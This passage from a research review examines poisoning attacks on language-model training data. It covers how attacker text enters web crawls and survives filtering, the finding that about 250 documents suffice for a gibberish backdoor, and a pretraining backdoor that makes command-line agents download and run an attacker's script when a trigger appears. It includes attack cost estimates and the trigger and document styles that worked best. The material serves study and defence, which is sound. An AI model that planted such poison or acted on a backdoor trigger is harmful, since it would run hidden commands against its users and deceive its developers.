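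The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no new kind of weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. They compared the problem to well-known flaws in ordinary software that remain dangerous because programmers don't always use the available protection. The reply is convincing, although the 1.8 million lost images suggest that maintainers left hashes out for better reasons than carelessness.

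For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker could not time an edit to just precede the copying. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so they would remove about 90% of randomly timed edits before the articles were copied. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make during that time. Editors reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number that survive by a factor of five. Neither measure helps much with articles that few people watch, or with false statements that look reasonable.

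Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, CISA and its partners later warned of both split-view poisoning and frontrunning by name in their May 2025 data security guidance.

### Getting text into a crawl

These defences need a trusted original to compare against, or editors who can correct mistakes, and a general web crawl has neither. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use as their main source of text for language models, releases a new crawl of roughly 2 billion pages each month. Anyone can publish a page and wait for Common Crawl's crawler to visit it.

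Three claims about poisoned crawls need separate evidence: that an outsider's text can enter a crawl, that it survives the filtering developers apply before training, and that it changes the finished model. People who write about the subject often merge these claims, but the evidence is strongest for the first.

In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl for content from the Pravda network. This group of pro-Kremlin websites has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab took page addresses from the English-language Pravda site's sitemap, a directory that websites provide for crawlers, and checked which pages Common Crawl had archived. The archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

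This is good evidence that propaganda enters the crawl in quantity, although all 40,000 pages would have made up only 0.002% of a single monthly release. DFRLab expects them to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy, but a count of archived pages can't support so strong a prediction. Experiments have planted simple backdoors with as few as 250 documents, but a backdoor's trigger is usually a phrase that appears nowhere else in the corpus. The corpus contains many other documents about the war in Ukraine, which can dilute the effect of a propaganda article on that subject.

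The audit also found that whether a website's text enters the dataset can depend on how the site loads it. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media under other names, runs many sites that Common Crawl has visited. These sites load article text with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, and DFRLab found no article text in the several archived pages it checked.

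Some people put bad text online to damage AI models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners an endless stream of faulty material to feed to AI companies' crawlers. Other activists run tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in a maze of computer-generated pages to waste its time.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 for the output of such tools. They began with eight web addresses that Reddit users had said were serving it, and read every archived page to confirm its contents. The archive contained output from three of the addresses, 564 different documents in total. Of these, 495 came from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit, and 14 from Poison Fountain.

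All three addresses belonged to the tools' developers. A separate website that passed on Poison Fountain's material did not appear in Common Crawl. Material intended as sabotage has therefore entered the archive, but by mid-2026 the archive held little evidence of the campaign to spread it across the web.

### How much injected text survives: the HalfLife estimate

Developers throw away most of a raw crawl. They extract the main text from each page, remove duplicates, keep the languages they want and discard pages that look like junk. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an attacker's text would get through these steps. The attacker uses software to post comments on other people's pages, as spammers and propagandists already do, but owns no websites and does not know which pages a developer will use.

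Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{captured})$$

A page is injectable if outsiders can add text to it, such as a comment. The comment is captured if it remains after software reduces the page to plain text, and kept if the page then passes the developer's filters. The researchers posted nothing online, to avoid harming real websites. They took pages from a Common Crawl release, replaced the real comments with their own short questions and answers, and ran the pages through the public tools used to build Dolma 3, the training corpus of the open model Olmo 3. They also checked on a private copy of WordPress, the most common platform for comments, that automated posting worked and that a posted comment appeared in the extracted text.

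| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages with injected comments that reach them, and only slightly more, 7.2%, of pages with their original comments. The difference is probably small because the filters score whole pages, and the injected comments averaged about 37 words, too few to change a typical page's score much. This would also explain why having GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds to get them past the filters did not help.

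Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But an attacker could affect that many documents only by commenting on every page with a comment section. The estimate is more useful for judging a small attack. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the attacker would have to go through about 190,000 pages chosen at random from the crawl. Most have no comment section and can be skipped, so the attacker would post between 6,000 and 7,000 comments, which automated spam tools could easily do.

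The true number is probably higher, because the 3.4% includes every page with comments, whether or not a stranger could post there. In a larger count by the same researchers, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages accepted comments without an account. If the attacker used only those pages, and they survived filtering at the same rate, the overall figure would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. HalfLife also doesn't account for spam filters, moderators who delete comments, or the chance that the crawler never returns to a page after the attacker posts on it.

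HalfLife also rules out advertising as a route. Advertisers place their own text on thousands of other people's pages, but the researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because the slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's JavaScript. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements appeared inside frames that hide their content from the surrounding page, and none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

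Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. After this rewriting, 65.3% of injected claims that one company was better than another remained, while a meaningless trigger phrase survived in 6.7% of documents and garbled text in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore offers some protection against crude backdoors but much less against ordinary-sounding falsehoods.

Whether the material survives also depends heavily on the developer's choice of filters, and Graf and colleagues tested only one set. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's text through reconstructions of three public pipelines. The one behind DCLM-baseline kept 0.1% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and C4's kept 50.8%. None of them removed text because it was inaccurate. Most removals came from a rule that most words on a page must contain a letter. Poison Fountain's output often broke this rule because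 it resembles technical documentation, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often.

Faulty program code got through more easily. Three annotators checked 164 samples of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found defects such as broken logic in 66.5% of them. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, a model for programmers, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. StarCoder2's corpus comes from public code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to one. Developers could catch errors that these filters miss by running code and checking that the functions it calls exist.

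Those percentages all come from reconstructed pipelines, but Zhang and colleagues also found one case in a real corpus. They searched more than 443 million documents from two of the crawls in FineWeb, a public training corpus. Common Crawl had archived 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls, and one of them was in FineWeb, with a timestamp that matched the archived copy to the second. One page is harmless by itself, but it shows that text from an anti-AI tool can get through a real developer's filters.

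Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, or comparing a page with earlier copies of itself to see what users have added. Removing comments is the simplest option and would block the route they studied, but would also lose some useful discussion. It would not have stopped the hotel owner, because users write everything on a forum.

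### Whether the text changes a model

Separately from their survival estimate, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on poisoned text. They wrote questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and mixed them directly into the pretraining data. They then gave each model new pairs of answers, identical except that the company names were swapped, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's chosen company. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

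The largest model scored 52.5% without poison and 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of its training tokens. Increasing the share to 0.1% raised its score to 71.5%. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers trained the models further on clean examples of helpful and safe conversation. In the largest model, the 11-point gap at the lowest share of poison shrank to about 2 points. At the highest share, the smallest model kept around 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%.

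This is mildly reassuring about crude attempts to promote a brand, since commercial assistants are much larger and go through more post-training than these models did. But the largest model tested had 1.3 billion weights, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes. The experiment also tested a general preference with no trigger, which ordinary post-training has many chances to correct because it affects every answer about the company. Post-training may never affect behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase.

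The doses are also hard to compare with HalfLife's 0.13%, which is a share of documents. A 37-word comment is a small part of most pages, so the corresponding share of tokens would be much lower.

DFRLab tested whether a large existing model had absorbed propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had not yet been through post-training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model produced the rest. The article, published in January 2023 by the Russian state broadcaster RT, made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued it almost word for word. DFRLab could not use the Pravda network for this test because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

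That makes it very likely that the article was in Llama's training data. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023, but Meta could have obtained it elsewhere. The test does not show what the model would tell someone who simply asked about the laboratories, since a model can memorise an article and still give an accurate answer. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is fair if it means that Llama's corpus contained Russian state propaganda. The audit contains no evidence that the Pravda network has changed any model.

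The investigators ran the same test on another Russian operation, Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one Doppelgänger site in 2023, but Llama reproduced none of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

No study has yet followed the same piece of text from a live website, through a developer's filters, to a change in a model's behaviour:

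| Study | Enters a dataset or crawl | Survives filtering | Changes a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Shown to be possible; they sent no poison | Not tested | Yes, in an image model trained on a private copy |
| Graf and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated, with one pipeline | Yes, in small models; mostly faded after post-training |
| DFRLab | Observed, about 40,000 Pravda pages | Not tested for Pravda; very likely for one RT article | Not tested for Pravda; RT article memorised |
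| Zhang and colleagues | Observed, 564 documents | Observed for one page; otherwise simulated | Not tested |

### Looking for a confirmed case

A brief search found no confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a production language model's training data. INSS (2026), a memorandum on data poisoning from an Israeli security institute, has a chapter on prominent real-world cases, but none of the four it lists is a clear example. Two are research studies: the work by Carlini and colleagues, and a 2018 experiment on a model for dosing the drug warfarin. The third is the Pravda network, whose effect on trained models nobody has measured. The fourth is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to repeat abuse in 2016 by talking to it after its release, not by planting text in a pretraining corpus.

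Two sources describe more recent cases, but neither account appears to have independent confirmation. The security company Lakera describes an incident in which a DeepSeek model supposedly learned a backdoor from instructions hidden in public code on GitHub. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), a software-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises reports of a covert trade in poisoning Chinese models.

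Other reports concern AI search, in which a model reads web pages while it answers a question. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes how members of a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say falsely that President Trump had died of rabies. A summary can repeat a false claim from a web page without any change to the model's weights, and the search company can fix the problem by blocking the page.

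The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software. When attackers exploited the React flaw, operators could look for traces on their own servers. To confirm that someone had poisoned a model, an investigator would need to find the planted text, establish that it was in the training corpus, and show that it changed the model's behavior. Most companies keep their corpora secret, so outsiders can rarely get past the first step. The company itself could do so only if it had recorded which pages it trained on and when it copied them.

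## How many poisoned documents it takes: the 250-document experiment

The target of 250 poisoned documents, which an attacker would have to post 6,000 to 7,000 comments to reach, comes from an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models to test whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents when the developer uses more clean data. They found that the number needed hardly increases, at least for a simple backdoor.

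### The earlier assumption

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data an attacker controls. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed a share of 0.1%. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights and tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards a product or a false fact. After ordinary post-training, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack persisted even when poison made up 0.001% of the data.

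In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, or about 600,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues later used. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who drew on a corpus that was 4.3% Wikipedia, considered poisoning 0.1% practical based on Carlini and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia. But no attacker could edit hundreds of thousands of articles. If attackers needed 0.1%, the developers of the largest models would have little to fear from outsiders.

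The 2024 experiment could not show whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the amount. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a 0.1% share always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. Separating the two requires holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the amount of clean text.

### The design

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model's corpus had about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of a fixed computing budget. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which made eight set-ups in total. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training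 data at random positions and ran each of the 24 combinations three times.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a short, unusual tag. Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary document, followed by the tag and a long run of random tokens. Anthropic suggests in its account of the study that someone might put such a trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve its pages. The researchers chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. To test for most other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, they would first have had to train every model further.

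They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that a language model considers unlikely:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given those before it. Pretraining tries to minimize the same kind of average as the one in brackets. A perplexity of 20 means a typical token had a probability of 1 in 20. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by then the text had visibly degraded. For a model whose normal text has a perplexity of 20, such an increase lowers a typical token's probability from 5% to below 1.5%.

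### The result

With 250 poisoned documents the attack succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents it failed at every size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.0035\% \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

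The table also gives the number of documents an attacker would have needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035%. The perplexity figures are approximate and come from Anthropic's descriptions of its charts.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share | Final rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 240 |
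| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model was the hardest to poison, although poisoned documents made up the largest share of its data. With 500 poisoned documents, this difference disappeared, and all four models ended with increases between 355 and 460.

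In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb after the models had seen about 100 to 125 of them. The threshold for this backdoor may therefore not be far above 100. The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, so a developer shouldn't treat 200 poisoned documents as safe just because 250 is the smallest number that worked.

It is also unclear whether documents are the right thing to count. The injected comments in Graf and colleagues' survival estimate averaged 37 words, so 250 of them would contain only about 3% as much text as 250 of these documents. An attacker who relies on comments might need many more than 6,000 or 7,000. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into a corpus could make that page bigger, which implies that length can make up for number, but the experiment did not test this.

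### Why extra clean text does so little

Souly and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models learn more from each example. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn a pattern. The two effects could roughly cancel out. The weaker result in the smallest model fits this explanation.

It can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the model's size stayed the same. The 600-million-weight model began to produce gibberish after seeing roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount or twice as much. A likely reason is that the clean text doesn't contain the trigger. Clean documents add many terms to the sum that pretraining minimises, but none of those terms concerns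 what comes after the trigger, so nothing corrects the model for predicting gibberish there. In the travel company's forum, a million more hotel reviews would outweigh a hotel owner's ordinary praise, but they would do much less to weaken the link between "copper lantern" and his hotel, because none of them contains the phrase.

### Tests on other backdoors and in fine-tuning

Training dozens of models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies from many points in training. They took the 6.9-billion-weight model from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it with poison mixed in. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German, which is harder than producing noise because the model still has to write sensible text. They varied the share of poison from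 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

How the poisoned samples were spread across training mattered a little. Training software processes text in batches and adjusts the model's weights after each one. When the researchers put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model has to go through a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, so crowding samples into the same batch wastes some of them. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered through the corpus, so the attack would need fewer of them.

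In another test, the researchers gave batches made up entirely of poison to copies of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 ordinary batches. About four poisoned batches were enough each time, despite the fourfold difference in earlier clean training. But each batch held 1,024 samples, so this attack took about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. Some of the difference must come from packing the poison into so few batches, and some may come from the harder behaviour being taught. In each set-up, the number of poisoned samples needed stayed constant as the clean data grew, but that number differed between set-ups, and the figure of 250 applies to the gibberish backdoor.

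Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers continued this training for at least 1,700 steps after the attack success rate had reached nearly 100%. The rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison, but with only three cases they could not explain the pattern. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes also switched to German in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. More clean training soon stopped this but left much of the backdoor in place. Poison that a model sees early in pretraining may therefore be weaker by the end but harder for a tester to find by accident.

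Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples in which the assistant refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

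They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. They also fitted a formula to these results, where $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones:

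$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Solving the formula for $\beta$ at a success rate of 80% gives about 32 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and 37 when $n$ is 100,000. Both numbers are lower than those in the experiment, probably because of rounding in the printed formula, so it is useful only for showing how the number needed changes with the amount of data. A hundredfold increase in data raises that number by about 17%, which is why the paper's title has the word "near-constant". Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the results as well.

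The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, made a much bigger difference. When the researchers lowered OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, the number of examples needed rose from 20 to 90. A developer's training settings may therefore affect its exposure to poisoning more than the size of its dataset does.

### Objections and replies

A fair criticism is that gibberish is easy to teach and does limited harm. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that success with gibberish in models far smaller than the leading ones does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy. Souly and colleagues accept that they tested only a narrow range of backdoors and that harder behaviours may need more data. They did find that the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant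 when they fine-tuned Llama to comply with harmful requests. But an attacker would have to tamper with the fine-tuning data, which developers usually collect and check themselves.

For pretraining, the evidence on harmful requests supports the critics. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens, nearly 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained, and the backdoor still had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, they suggest that this attack needs more examples than the others, since the model did not learn to hold a coherent conversation from the poisoned data. The 250-document result is not evidence that a few hundred web pages can disable a chatbot's safety training.

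The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow. Souly and colleagues argue that larger models should, if anything, be easier to poison, because a bigger corpus gives attackers more places to put their documents while the number they need hardly changes. That is a reasonable guess, since the trend held over a twentyfold range of model sizes. But the experiment covered a much narrower range of training text per weight, from about 10 to 40 tokens. Many developers now train on far more, and no one has tested whether 250 documents would still be enough.

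Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. They tried a rough substitute on the German backdoor, fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers. This brought the attack success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer would not know to target. In the 2024 experiment, the gibberish backdoor survived post-training that was not designed to remove it. Whether a backdoor survives therefore seems to depend on whether post-training covers the planted behaviour.

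The publicity left out some of these limits. The AI Security Institute's announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, says that backdoors can make models leak sensitive data, but omits that the backdoor in this experiment produced only gibberish. Anthropic's account is more careful, and it also defends the decision to publish. Anthropic argues that publishing helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. It adds that attackers were already limited mainly by access to training data, and less by the number of examples they could insert. The first argument is sound. The second is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that the result may make poisoning more feasible than people had believed, since needing fewer examples helps an attacker only if he was limited by how many he could insert.

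### Later results

No one appears to have repeated the full pretraining experiment, at these sizes or larger. Several studies from 2026 bear on it less directly.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. In one test they put 2,500 poisoned documents into a corpus of 100 billion tokens, ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment and slightly more poisoned text, about 500,000 tokens. After post-training, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, but the result confirms that a harder behaviour needs more than 250 documents. It does not show that the poisoned share of the corpus matters, because Hu and colleagues kept the corpus size fixed.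 They also found that the same poison worked better in larger models, as Souly and colleagues' explanation predicts.

Clean data can even help an attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an obsolete one from an 1838 book. When Michael then asked unrelated questions, the model answered in a 19th-century style only 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names raised the figure to 71.9%, while it stayed low for other users. In the poisoned examples alone, the old-fashioned style could have been linked to either birds or Michael, and the clean examples ruled out birds.

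Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model. The fraction of the planted trait that the trained model shows when it sees the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones (from 0 to 1), and $a$ and $c$ are constants that describe how strongly the model resists change. As similar clean data grows without limit, the last term vanishes and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$. The share of poison is then close to zero, but the effect depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This is the pattern that Souly and colleagues found, although the model describes fine-tuning and nobody has tested it on pretraining.

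In the experiments, more clean data did weaken the poison's effect once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. That can't be true of every backdoor, because the gibberish attack worked even though 250 documents scattered through 260 billion tokens would leave almost every batch without a poisoned example. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of post-training on human preferences, in which a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers failed when poison made up less than about 5% of the data.

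The share matters more when the poison has no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, $\Delta$, approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

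Here $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage shrinks as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. This makes sense because corrupted text without a trigger affects the same predictions as clean text, so adding clean text reduces its influence. Propaganda and product promotion probably fall in between. In Graf and colleagues' smallest model, preference for the promoted company rose by 3.0 percentage points when poison made up 0.001% of tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%, with no sign of a threshold like the one for gibberish.

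### What a developer should count

A developer worried about backdoors should therefore set screening targets as numbers of documents. Suppose a filter removes 99% of poisoned pages. If an attacker gets 5,000 pages into the crawl, 50 survive, which is too few for the gibberish backdoor. If the attacker gets 50,000 in, 500 survive, and the attack would probably work however large the rest of the corpus is. Reading a sample by hand would be unlikely to reveal the problem. If 250 documents in a corpus of a billion were poisoned, someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.25% chance of seeing even one of them.

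## A backdoor from pretraining that reaches a finished agent

Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor in models that had only been through pretraining. Developers put models through post-training before most people use them, and this might remove a backdoor by accident. In October 2026 Hu and colleagues tested whether a much more dangerous backdoor would survive. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the resulting models into command-line agents, which are models whose answers another program runs as commands on a computer. If someone asks for all log files older than a week, for example, the agent writes the command to find them. Hu and colleagues then checked whether the finished agents would try to run an attacker's command.

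The planted command downloads a script from a web address and runs it. The attacker owns the address and can replace the script at any time, so he can poison the training data before deciding what to do to the machine. This is remote code execution, as in the React flaw, but the cause is in the model's weights.

### From a poisoned corpus to a working agent

Hu and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the architecture of the open Qwen3 models. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens in about 500,000 short documents. Every model then went through three stages of post-training on clean data:

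- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learned to imitate about 140,000 example answers, nearly half of them to command-line and coding requests.
- **Preference training:** the model learned from 9,369 pairs of answers to favour the safer answer in each pair.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model repeatedly attempted 200 command-line tasks, and a program rewarded the commands that worked.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string of unusual symbols, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name. Computers at that company would probably have such paths already, so the attacker would not need to plant anything once the agent was in use.

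The researchers also wrote the poisoned documents in two styles. Some were imitation chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated in technical prose that the trigger should produce the command, for instance in a manual page or a note about a software change. The researchers trained each poisoned model on one trigger and one style, with three copies of every combination.

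### How often the agents produced the command

To test each trigger, Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 new requests and had the agent answer each one 32 times. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the attacker's command, but they did not run the commands. They used a language model to check a sample of these answers, and it classified 98.5% of the commands from the file-path tests and 93.7% from the rare-string tests as ones that would have worked. The table gives average results after all post-training for models whose poisoned training data stated the rule.

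| Weights | File path: at least once in 32 tries | File path: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The attack worked better in larger models with either trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But copies of the same model varied a lot. The three 1.7-billion-weight models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% with the file path. The trend is less clear for the rare string, because the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlapped. The leading commercial models are far larger than any of these, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues at that size.

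The researchers used 32 tries because a model chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time. A deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success, so this is a sensible measure of the risk to a whole company. The single-try figures measure the risk of a single request, although with the file path even that was about one in two for the largest model.

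The two measures together also show how the successes were distributed. If every request had the same chance $p$ of producing the command on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

In the 4-billion-weight model where the rare string worked best, the command appeared in 4.0% of single tries. From that rate, the formula predicts at least one success on 73% of requests, but the actual figure was 20%. The successes were therefore concentrated in that 20% of requests, where the agent produced the command on about a fifth of tries. An attacker would gain more by getting the trigger into many different requests than by having one request repeated.

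Ordinary tests of ability showed nothing unusual. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, they chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model. On routine requests without the trigger, poisoned agents of all sizes produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries.

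The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may not be due to the triggers alone, because the requests differed too. The rare-string requests were routine jobs involving files, logs and disks, and the researchers had removed any that asked for a download or installation. The file-path requests were for setting up machines, and one published example is a request to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request. The unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command, but this doesn't rule out an effect from the requests, because those models had never seen the attacker's web address.

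A better control would have been to give the poisoned models the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path. Hu and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how much the name mattered. If the backdoor also responded to other setup requests, it would affect more victims, but the developer would be much more likely to find it.

### Why stated rules outlasted demonstrations

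Demonstrations were far less effective. With them, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command on 3.2% of file-path requests and none of the rare-string requests, even with 32 tries.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of replying in a chat, while a stated rule teaches it something more like a fact about how a computer system works. Clean post-training can overwrite the chat habit because it consists largely of chats with normal replies. It also teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools, but it contains nothing that contradicts the fact. The finished agent can then use the fact when choosing a command, even in a chat format that never appeared in the poison.

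Two results support this explanation. Before post-training, the 4-billion-weight models produced the command for 30% of file-path requests on average, with individual models ranging from 1% to 85%. Clean fine-tuning raised the average to 92% because it taught the models how an agent responds to a request, and they then acted on what they had learned from the poison. The backdoor also worked about equally well with file paths that had appeared in the poison (92.2% after fine-tuning) and new ones (92.0%), so the models had learned something more general than a list of paths.

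However, the comparison between the styles was not perfectly controlled. The researchers used 50 kinds of document, such as manuals and forum answers, for the stated rules but only 20 for the demonstrations, and the greater variety may explain some of the difference. They also did not test separately whether the models believed the rule.

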